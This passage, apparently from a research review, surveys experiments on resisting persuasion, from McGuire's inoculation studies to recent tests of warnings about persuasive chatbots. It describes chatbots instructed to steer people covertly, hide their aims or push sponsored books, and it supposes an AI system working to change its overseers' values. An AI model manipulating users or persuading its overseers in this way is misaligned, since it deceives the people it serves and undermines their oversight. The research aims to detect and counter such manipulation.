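The attack lowered an undefended belief by about six points. Refuted objections prevented roughly 60% of that drop, while supporting arguments prevented about 12%, which could be due to chance.

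Before the attack, the supportive defence had looked better, raising belief to about 14.3, compared with 13.9 for refuted objections. McGuire called this pattern the paper tiger effect. A committee that has just heard several good reasons for its policy may sound firmer than one that has worked through the objections, but still be easier to talk out of it.

Some participants had to write their own defences instead of reading them. In the refutational condition, their belief after the attack averaged about 9.3, compared with 11.3 for those who read the rebuttals. Foster reports that about half of the participants who wrote without an outline produced at most one defensive argument. This is a problem for a bare warning, because people who receive one have to do much the same thing without even being told to write anything down.

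Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 679 Dutch students, using one of McGuire's truisms (the benefits of antibiotics) and a modern one (the importance of investing in education). After an attack two to seven days later, belief fell by 2.22 points among students who had received no treatment, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 1.40 among those who had read refuted objections. The standardised effect of inoculation was about −0.42 compared with no treatment and −0.52 compared with supporting arguments.

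The finding has held up, but these figures probably overstate the effect. The inoculated students started slightly lower than the untreated ones (12.91 compared with 13.13), so their scores had less room to fall. After the attack they were ahead by 0.60 points, less than the 0.82-point difference between the two groups' changes. Fransen and colleagues also measured belief only after the treatment and invited back only students who scored at least 10, so the results leave out anyone whose belief the refuted objections had already lowered below 10. On the topic of antibiotics alone, the difference between inoculation and no treatment could have been due to chance.

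### Attacks that nobody previewed

Rebutting one objection may not help against a different one. McGuire tested whether it does with 168 students at the University of Illinois, who read the defence and the attack in the same session. Belief averaged 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence.

| Defence before the attack | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
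|---|---|---|
| Refuted objections only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting arguments | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Reading objections along with their refutations protected participants almost completely against those same objections, but not at all against new ones. When participants also read supporting arguments, much of the protection carried over to the new objections.

McGuire proposed that a refuted objection shocks people into looking for reasons to support their belief, but that they need time to find them. In two earlier experiments, with gaps of two days and a week, refutations had protected people against new objections. Vinson gives figures for an experiment with a one-week gap, in which the attack reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73 among people with no defence, but only to 8.70 among people who had read rebuttals of other objections. Those who had read rebuttals also rated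 the attack's arguments as less credible, at about 47 out of 70, compared with 54 among people with no defence. The benefit of a delay fits the forewarning experiments, in which a few minutes' wait increased resistance on topics that mattered to people.

### Adding a warning to each defence

In 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis combined inoculation with forewarning. Participants read supporting arguments, rebuttals of the objections the attack would use, or rebuttals of other objections. Some also received a warning that an attack was coming.

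According to Vinson, belief after the attack averaged 11.67 with a warning and 10.93 without one. The whole difference came from people who had read supporting arguments. If the three groups were about equal in size, the overall gain of 0.74 implies a gain of roughly two points in that group.

McGuire and Papageorgis had expected a warning to help the supportive group most. They reasoned that supporting arguments for a truism seem obvious, so people have little reason to absorb them until they learn that someone disagrees. A refuted objection already shows them that someone does, which makes a separate warning redundant. Vinson also describes a 1965 experiment in which Anderson and McGuire did the opposite of warning people and reassured them about their belief beforehand. This made supporting arguments less protective but did not weaken refutations.

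Everyone in the 1962 comparison had some kind of defence, so it can't show how well a warning works alone. It does suggest that a warning helps people most when they also have arguments for their own side. An overseer who hears that an AI system intends to change their values, and then rereads the case for the policy they already support, might get much of the benefit of inoculation without anyone having to predict the system's arguments.

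### What the pooled results add

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. Fransen and colleagues, who include Rains, quote its main results in a different unit. After conversion to standardised effects, the attack persuaded inoculated people about 0.43 less than untreated people (interval 0.38 to 0.48) and about 0.22 less than people who had read supporting arguments (interval 0.12 to 0.32). The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own experiments because he published too few statistics.

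The advantage of refutations over supporting arguments is much smaller than in the experiments on truisms. McGuire had predicted something like this, because people already know that others disagree about a controversial subject and so have a reason to take in supporting arguments without any further threat. Pryor and Steinfatt's 1978 study, as summarised by Vinson, supports him. It found that supporting arguments protected moderately or strongly held beliefs as well as refutations did. Isaacs and Atkins (1972), in *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement Levels*, confirmed McGuire's predictions for a truism with low involvement but not for one with high involvement.

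Truisms also go out of date. When Fransen and colleagues tested the original statements on 56 students, none reached the average score of 13 they required for a truism.

Wood and Quinn's average for a warning was −0.38, and Banas and Rains's for a full inoculation was −0.43, which taken alone would suggest that the refuted arguments add almost nothing. But the two averages come from different experiments on different topics, and the inoculation studies were often harder tests, because many inoculations had to work days or weeks later rather than within minutes. Banas and Rains found about as much resistance after several days as immediately, with signs of a decline after two weeks. They did not find the pattern McGuire had expected, in which resistance would rise as people gathered arguments and then fall as they lost interest.

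They also found no reliable difference between attacks that used the refuted objections and attacks that used others. This agrees with McGuire's results after a delay, and it matters in practice because nobody can preview every argument.

The evidence that threat motivates people to build defences is weak. If it does, treatments that make them feel more threatened should produce more resistance, but Banas and Rains found no significant relationship. Poor measurement could be the reason. Banas and Adam Richards later argued that the usual questionnaire measures apprehension more than the motivation to defend a belief. It is also possible that people resist mainly because they remember the rebuttals, in which case a warning and an inoculation have less in common than the theory implies.

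An experiment on climate change, led by Sander van der Linden, came closer to separating the two parts. Participants learned that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and later saw a misleading petition that suggested otherwise. Before seeing the petition, some read only a general warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public about how much scientists disagree. Others also read a rebuttal of the petition, which pointed out that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that estimates of the scientific consensus ended 6.5 percentage points higher with the general warning alone and almost 13 points higher with both the warning and the rebuttal.

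The rebuttal thus roughly doubled how much of the accurate message's effect survived, but participants still kept only about two thirds of the gain made by people who heard the fact and never saw the petition. The general warning was also stronger than a declaration of intent, because participants were told that the persuaders were acting in bad faith. And the question had a factual answer, which made a decisive rebuttal possible, whereas few moral arguments have a flaw as plain as a dead signatory on a petition.

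### From refuting claims to teaching techniques

Rebutting every false claim takes a lot of work, and a new claim can spread before anyone has answered it. Many researchers therefore teach people to recognise the techniques that misleading messages share, such as impersonating experts or stirring up anger. In *Bad News*, an online game by Jon Roozenbeek and van der Linden, players run a fake news site and use these techniques to gain followers. The weakened dose is an example of a technique, which players should later recognise whatever the subject. Researchers often use "prebunking" for both this approach and advance rebuttals of specific claims.

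Technique training brings inoculation close to persuasion knowledge, since it teaches people how persuaders operate. Fransen and colleagues think it loses a benefit of McGuire's method, in which people think about why they hold a particular belief and that belief becomes harder to change. Learning to spot manipulation does not necessarily strengthen any belief, and recognising a message as misleading may not stop it from having an effect. Studies of technique training often measure how reliable people think a message is, which does not show whether it changed their minds.

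Training people to recognize manipulative techniques also offers little protection against a persuader who doesn't use them, such as an AI system that states its aim and then argues from accurate facts. Rebuttals of particular arguments would still be relevant, if someone could write them.

### Inoculation by AI during an election

Writing inoculations has become much cheaper. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write and deliver them around the 2024 US presidential election. The polling firm YouGov recruited 5,432 registered voters for a first survey between 24 October and 4 November, and 4,385 of them answered a second between 11 and 15 November.

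Each voter was assigned one of two topics, non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people still registered. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article. In the treatment group, the chatbot introduced two rumours on the topic, presented the evidence against them and asked for the person's reaction. The control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours, and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10.

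| Outcome (0–10 scale) | Effect straight after reading | Effect at the second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assigned rumours | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national election | +0.16 | +0.08 |

All of these except the last are distinguishable from zero. After reading the articles, the control group moved about 0.19 points towards the rumours and the treated group moved about 0.13 points away from them. Once people knew who had won, their confidence in the election shifted so much that any lasting effect of the treatment would have been hard to see.

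Linegar and colleagues interpret the result for the other topic as broader resistance to election rumours. But nobody read an article promoting those rumours during the study, so the result shows that people believed them less, not that they could resist such an article. The same caution applies to the whole experiment. Belief in the rumours averaged 4.7 before the treatment, and about 7 among Republicans, so the chatbot was arguing against something many people already half believed, whereas McGuire was trying to protect beliefs his students already held.

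The effects were small, at a third of a point or less on the assigned rumours. The chatbot was not clearly more effective than the article, but only 624 people were assigned to the article, too few to detect a modest difference. The study shows that an AI system can deliver a useful inoculation on a large scale. Because no group received only a warning, it does not show how much the refutations added to telling voters that false rumours were coming.

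### Who can supply the weakened arguments?

Inoculation gives people arguments they can use in reply, while a bare warning doesn't. Studies have also shown its effect lasting for days, but almost nobody has tested a bare warning over such a period. Inoculation's advantage is substantial for people who have never had to defend a belief, but it may be quite small for those who know the subject well and already have their objections ready.

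Inoculation must be written by someone who knows roughly what the persuader will argue and wants the listener to resist it. Linegar and colleagues met both conditions. They gave GPT-4o the articles that promoted the rumours, and experts reviewed its early drafts while the team refined the instructions. A persuader can give a warning about itself because a warning doesn't require either condition.

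A persuader knows its own arguments best but has no reason to help listeners resist them. If it raises objections, it will normally do so to answer them, which can inoculate listeners against the opposing side instead. In an experiment that McGuire built on, Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) found that people who had heard a two-sided message, which mentioned the opposing arguments, resisted later counterpropaganda better than people who had heard only one side. An AI system that announced its aim and answered the best-known objections to its view would seem fair, but it might also make its overseers more resistant to colleagues who later tried to change their minds back.

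Someone else would therefore have to write the inoculation, perhaps a colleague or a second AI system that had already seen the arguments. That author would also have to be right that the belief deserves protection, because refuting objections can strengthen a mistaken belief as well as a sound one. Doctors no longer recommend yearly chest X-rays for everyone, and students whose belief in them McGuire had successfully inoculated would have been slower to accept the change.

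## Does disclosure work when the persuader is an AI?

A persuader can supply a warning more easily than an inoculation, and several teams have recently tested warnings on people who talk to chatbots, with conflicting results. In experiments on political opinions, people warned that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them changed their views about half as much as people who were not warned. In an experiment on shopping and another on conspiracy theories, a notice made no detectable difference. Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI has usually had no effect.

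Chatbots have enough influence for a warning to matter. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 UK adults. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

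### Telling people that it is an AI

An identity disclosure is a notice that the other party is an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that the message came from an expert AI model, others read that it came from a human policy expert, and a third group saw no label.

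Gallegos and colleagues found that support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96). People who saw the AI label moved about a point less than those who saw the human one, which could be chance. The labels had no clear effect even though 92% of the people who saw one believed it. However, the word "expert" in the AI label may have offset some distrust of AI, and the researchers chose little-discussed policies on which they expected people to be open to persuasion.

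In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it in a live conversation. Some participants expected to talk to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no reliable difference between the AI and "expert" groups. The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding participants who detected the AI did not change the result.

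One newer experiment did find a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a student. People also judged the AI to be less neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health feels more personal than most conspiracy theories and that the public has become warier of AI. Part of the difference could also arise because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been harder to persuade, although they resembled the others in age, education and initial belief.

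Even if that difference is real, it comes from comparing an AI identified as an AI with one falsely presented as human. Most chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, so a label gives them little new information.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure, a notice of what the other party is trying to make the listener think or do. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and used facts and evidence, following the instructions that were most persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

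The only thing that differed between the three groups was what they saw on the survey page:

- The first group saw an ordinary chat window with no notice.
- The second group first saw a card with an official "AI generated" badge, and then a banner around the chat with the same information. This imitated the kind of notice that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires.
- The third group saw the same card with more text, beginning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. The banner repeated that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion.

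Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The AI label was practically equivalent to no notice, since the data ruled out a difference larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98% remembered it. But 98% of the group given no notice also knew that they had talked to an AI, and 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

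The effect of the intent disclosure (d = −0.25) is somewhat smaller than Wood and Quinn's average for warnings about human speakers, although the studies differ too much for a close comparison. About a fifth of the people who saw the notice did not recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice lowered persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in, compared with about 7 points for the whole group.

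The estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies, but the statistical model pulls estimates for individual policies towards the overall average, so this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems. The reduction was also similar for the more persuadable and less persuadable halves of the policies, which is more useful evidence. However, all 60 came from the more persuadable part of a larger pool, so the experiment does not show what a notice does on topics where chatbots have little influence.

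People who saw the intent disclosure also reported more counterarguing than the label group, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. Their anger was only 0.13 points higher, which could be chance, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. This fits better with the view that warned people resist by looking for objections than with the view that they resist because they resent the pressure. People answered the counterarguing questions after giving their final opinion rating, so they might have been explaining that rating to themselves. The chat transcripts help with this problem because people wrote their messages before the rating. In the intent group, 15.5% used a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups.

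People who saw the notice wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0), so it did not drive them away. However, everyone had to complete two rounds, which a real campaign could not require.

### Who gave the notice, and what else it revealed

Two features of this design limit what it implies for an AI that announces its own aim. The first is that the notice came from the survey page. The chatbot didn't know whether a participant had read its instructions, so it argued the same way in either case. This isolates the effect of the notice, but no participant heard the persuader disclose anything. People may respond differently to a speaker who volunteers an aim, as they did in the experiments by Sah and colleagues, where an adviser's own disclosure put more pressure on listeners than a third party's.

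Second, participants learned that the chatbot was hiding its aim, as well as what that aim was. They read that it had been instructed not to admit that it was trying to persuade them, and then saw it follow that instruction. They felt a little more deceived than people who saw only the AI label (2.02 compared with 1.74 on a seven-point scale). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the aim, the method and the concealment together and can't separate their effects.

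The same problem affects the findings on the campaign behind the chatbot. Everyone knew the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Compared with the label group, people who saw the intent disclosure rated the campaign's approach as less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and supported penalties against it more strongly, by 0.35 points. The questions about penalties included whether such an organisation is untrustworthy and whether the public should hold it accountable. On average, people still rated the approach slightly above the middle of the acceptability scale. They may have disapproved partly of the use of a persuasive chatbot and partly of the instruction to hide its purpose. An organisation that disclosed its aim and had nothing to hide might meet less disapproval.

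### Does the warning have to be specific?

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present information selectively. The general version did not mention what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

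In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four opinion ratings with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. In the second, xAI's Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. Some participants also learned that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with a particular statement.

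Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The reduction was only about two points on a 0–100 scale, because the chatbots moved people much less on some topics than on others. The percentage may be an underestimate. The chatbot usually argued against the person's initial answer, and people who give a fairly extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the apparent persuasion would therefore have happened without the chatbot's arguments, and a warning could not have prevented it.

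In the second experiment, the general warning reduced opinion change by 3.23 points, and the specific warning, which named the direction of persuasion, reduced it by 3.50. This difference was not detectable, but the groups were small enough that the true difference could be about three points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of the warning itself. The result therefore doesn't show that specific information is useless.

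In Orchinik and Rand's study, general trust in AI fell by 0.83 points on a 0–100 scale, which was not significantly different from zero. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings that a chatbot was politically biased did lower general trust slightly (d = −0.10). Orchinik and Rand could have missed a drop that small.

### Shoppers who followed the chatbot anyway

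The strongest evidence against relying on disclosure comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and told them they could receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

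| How the participant shopped | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

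The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, not a significant change (p = .47 after correction for multiple comparisons). They made people somewhat better at identifying the promoted books. Accuracy rose from 18% to 35% on a measure that counted people who noticed no bias as zero.

In this setting, the openly promotional chatbot also sold more sponsored books than the secretive one. To avoid detection, the secretive models tailored their pitches less and described the other books more fairly.

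At the end, participants could keep their chosen book or take a $1 bonus. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along, so they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

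Most people therefore stood by their decision, but the test was narrow. Only about a third had kept the book in the first place, so a fall of 5 percentage points means roughly one in seven of them gave it up. Participants also couldn't exchange it for another book, so someone who now wished they had picked a different novel might still have preferred the one they had to a dollar.

### A plain announcement before a debate about conspiracies

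A newer experiment comes closest to plainly announcing an intent to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They started with a standard conversation in which GPT-4 argued against a theory the participant had named, then changed one feature at a time. In one version, they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.

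Belief fell by 9.1 points among the 132 people who received this announcement. The difference from the 333 people in the standard conversation was 1.79 points, well within the range of chance. Presenting the exchange as a debate didn't noticeably weaken the effect either. Only instructing the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument weakened it substantially.

Costello and colleagues planned for groups of about 150, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect. The group that received the announcement was slightly smaller. Their result makes a halving unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and a smaller reduction remains quite possible.

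### Alerts during the conversation

People may forget a notice they read before a conversation, or fail to connect it with what the chatbot later writes. Two teams have tried pointing out manipulation as it happens.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it nudged someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants saw a notice after the third reply explaining that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and they could click to see the phrase, how it might work on them and which hidden incentive it might serve.

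Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without these alerts and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78% (d = −0.50). People who saw the alerts rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, and were less inclined to act on its advice. General trust in AI fell in both groups, but by the time it was measured, everyone had learned that the chatbot was manipulative.

This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, probably in part because of the experiment's design. The chatbot used emotional manipulation, which may be easier to discredit than evidence. It also had instructions to back off when a person resisted, so people the alerts had made sceptical would have faced less pressure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not have this complication.

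A practical obstacle is that, for now, alerts of this kind require access to the persuader's plans or a persuader that reports its tactics truthfully. The tags were accurate because the software read them from the chatbot's plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

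In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to monitor people's conversations with a chatbot. The 150 participants used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. It tried to steer them ten times, with tactics such as flattery or a lopsided comparison of two hotels. When the program detected one of these tactics, a cartoon dog in the corner of the screen barked.

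People followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions without any intervention and 53.7% with the barking-dog alert. When they also had to write a reply to each alert before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. Briefings about the tactics before the conversation did not significantly reduce compliance, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It provides some support for alerts at the moment of manipulation, but it is too small to show that they work better than advance warnings.

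The alerts changed what people did in this experiment, but those who resisted did not seem to notice more manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, yet 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the alerts did not clearly change how much manipulation they reported. By contrast, people who saw labels in the bookshop experiment detected more promotion but still bought nearly as many promoted books.

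A small study found a pattern similar to the bookshop's. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. After learning about the sensors, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. Still, asking people how persuasive or manipulative a chatbot seemed is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed their minds.

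### Why do the results conflict?

The table lists the experiments that disclosed something about a chatbot's aims or tactics and measured the effect on opinions or choices.

| Experiment | What people learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot must change your opinion and hide that aim | Opinion change halved |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can manipulate people and give one-sided information | Opinion change cut by 48% |
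| Smith and colleagues | Which manipulative tactics and hidden incentives lay behind a reply | Belief change cut by 78% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | A reply seemed to contain a manipulative tactic | Compliance fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot would promote some products, and which ones | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their minds | No detectable change |

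Statistical power accounts for only part of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people in each group, enough to detect a change of around 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a real effect of 5 or 6 points. The instruction to promote books added 34.4 points to the share of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with a chatbot that only listed those books first. If the warning and labels had halved that influence, a drop of about 17 points, the study would probably have detected it. Judging from the reported standard errors, their true effect was probably between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of 1, which means they probably removed at most a little over a third of the chatbot's influence.

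Another weakness of that comparison is that the two groups came from separate studies. The group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with labels in February. The samples may have differed in some way that hid part of the effect, although the recruitment method was the same and the gap was only a few weeks.

Involvement does not explain why disclosure worked in some experiments and failed in others, even though older warnings worked best on people with something at stake. The shoppers were choosing a novel that cost only a few dollars, but they expected to receive it, whereas nobody in the political experiments expected the conversation to change government policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the importance of their assigned issue at only about 43 out of 100, and the intent disclosure still halved the chatbot's effect. People who describe a conspiracy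 theory they find compelling presumably care about it to some extent, yet disclosure failed with them. Involvement may still matter within each kind of task.

A better explanation for the bookshop result is that shoppers had to choose a book and had no earlier opinion to fall back on. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a flat tax can keep their existing view, but a shopper who distrusts a recommendation still has to pick a book, and most of what they know about the alternatives comes from the same chatbot. The models wrote much longer descriptions of the sponsored books and often added caveats to the others. According to Salvi and colleagues, these caveats and flat descriptions of rival books were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. A "Sponsored" label doesn't supply the missing information. It also gives no reason to think the book is bad, and the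 sponsored books usually weren't worse than the others, since the researchers had picked them at random.

The trip-planning experiment supports this explanation. It also measured choices, but in eight of the ten cases people could decline the chatbot's suggestion, and the alerts worked. The explanation does not account for the conspiracy experiment, where people had a belief to return to that most had held with some confidence.

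One possibility is that arguments about facts are harder to resist than arguments about policy. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Using facts does not by itself protect a persuader from the effect of a warning, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied heavily on them, and Orchinik and Rand found that how much warnings reduced persuasion did not vary significantly across topics and styles of argument. But a warned person who looks for objections is more likely to find good ones to a tax policy than to the evidence against a conspiracy theory.

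The wording of the notices may explain more of the conflict. In the four experiments where disclosure clearly worked, people learned something discreditable about the persuader, either that it was hiding its aim or that it might be manipulating them or leaving things out. In the two where it did not clearly work, they learned only that the chatbot would promote certain products or try to change their minds, which it could do honestly. Salvi and colleagues offer a related explanation for their own result, that the labels marked a product's status but did not help people recognise the chatbot's descriptions as persuasion.

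This pattern rests on six experiments that also differ in topic, model and measure, and it is easy to find patterns once the results are in. Older research with human speakers also counts against it, because a bare statement of intent was enough to reduce persuasion. Perhaps people in the 1960s and 1970s heard such a statement as a hint of trickery, while people who talk to chatbots now expect them to have some purpose. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot and topics, telling both that it will try to change their minds, and telling only one that it has been instructed to hide that aim.

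## Do warned people judge arguments better, or only believe less?

Whether a warning that halves a chatbot's influence does good or harm depends on whether the chatbot is right. Scrutiny and resistance can lower average agreement by the same amount, so a study can distinguish the two only if it includes both sound and unsound arguments. Neither Orchinik and Rand nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr varied the soundness of the arguments in their experiments on chatbot warnings. Most of the relevant evidence comes from older work on message quality and from research on fake news, where the researchers know which items are true.

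### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip will never miss a plane but will raise many false alarms, while one who reports only the clearest blips will raise few false alarms but miss some planes. You can't tell much from either habit about how well the operator can distinguish a plane from static.

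The same reasoning applies to a listener who hears arguments. Sound arguments seem more convincing on average than unsound ones, but the two kinds overlap, since some bad arguments are appealing and some good ones are hard to follow. The listener accepts any argument that seems convincing enough to pass a threshold. Accepting a sound argument is a hit, and accepting an unsound one is a false alarm. The listener's sensitivity, or discernment, is

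d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the listener can't tell the two kinds of argument apart. A second number, c, describes the threshold. It is the negative of the average of the two z values, and is higher for stricter listeners.

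The table gives invented figures for one listener before a warning and for two ways in which the warning might change that listener.

| Listener | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After it, with blanket distrust | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | +0.39 |
| After it, with real scrutiny | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |

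Blanket distrust nearly halves the share of bad arguments that people accept, but it also makes them reject more good ones. They have raised their threshold for accepting any argument without getting better at telling good arguments from bad.

Suppose the listener hears 50 sound and 50 unsound arguments. Before the warning, the listener accepts 55 of them and makes 35 mistakes, either by accepting unsound arguments or by rejecting sound ones. Blanket distrust cuts the number accepted to 36 but raises the number of mistakes to 36. Scrutiny cuts the number accepted only to 45, but it reduces mistakes to 25. An experimenter who measured only persuasion would therefore wrongly conclude that blanket distrust was the better defence.

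Blanket distrust can still be sensible. It reduces the listener's mistakes from 39 in a hundred to about 25 if nine in ten of the speaker's arguments are unsound. It also makes sense when accepting a bad argument does much more damage than rejecting a good one. But this protection comes from knowing something about the speaker, and it disappears if the speaker usually makes sound arguments.

Persuasion researchers more often compare average attitudes after strong and weak messages than count accepted arguments. The gap between those averages is a reasonable measure of scrutiny, but it can mislead when people are very trusting or very suspicious. For example, a listener with the original d′ of 0.78 who accepts only 2% of unsound arguments will accept about 10% of sound ones. The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 8, even though the listener can tell sound arguments from unsound ones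 just as well as before.

### Do people read a doubtful source more closely?

If a warning makes people doubt the speaker, they may check the arguments instead of taking them on trust. *Source Attributions and Persuasion* (Priester and Petty, 1995) reports three experiments that tested this idea. The researchers varied how honest a speaker seemed, either by describing the speaker's past honesty or by having the speaker take an expected or unexpected position. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

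People low in need for cognition paid closer attention to the substance of the message when they doubted the speaker's honesty than when they assumed it. People high in need for cognition scrutinised the message whoever was speaking.

The third experiment measured scrutiny by the gap in attitudes between people given strong arguments and people given weak ones. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) gives the reasoning behind it. People expect speakers to argue for whatever benefits them. A politician who praises environmental protection to environmentalists might mean it or might just want their votes, so listeners have to judge the case for themselves. A politician who praises it to factory owners risks losing votes, so listeners tend to conclude that what he says must be true. In the experiment, a speaker who took the unexpected position seemed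 more trustworthy, and the gap in attitudes shrank.

This is the best evidence here that suspicion can improve judgement, but Priester and Petty varied the speaker's honesty, and announcing an intent to persuade could make a speaker seem more or less honest. If the announcement makes people suspicious, those who would otherwise have paid little attention to the arguments may start to check them. If people trust the speaker more for being candid, they may check less, even though the announcement was supposed to encourage scrutiny.

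Surprise may also affect how carefully people consider a message. Petty, Fleming and colleagues had students read a short essay about who should receive a university scholarship. When the writer was a finalist but recommended another finalist, students found him more trustworthy. When he instead favoured another group over his own, they were surprised but did not trust him more, perhaps because the choice could look disloyal. In a second experiment, this kind of surprise made people process the message more thoroughly. If an AI system unexpectedly announced a plan to change people's values, they might consider its message carefully for the same reason, at least until they got used to such announcements.

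These researchers usually test arguments in advance and call them strong if people who think about them respond favourably, so a strong argument in this sense isn't necessarily sound. A skilled persuader could write an unsound argument that passes this test, and a reader who examined it carefully might be more convinced by it than one who skimmed it.

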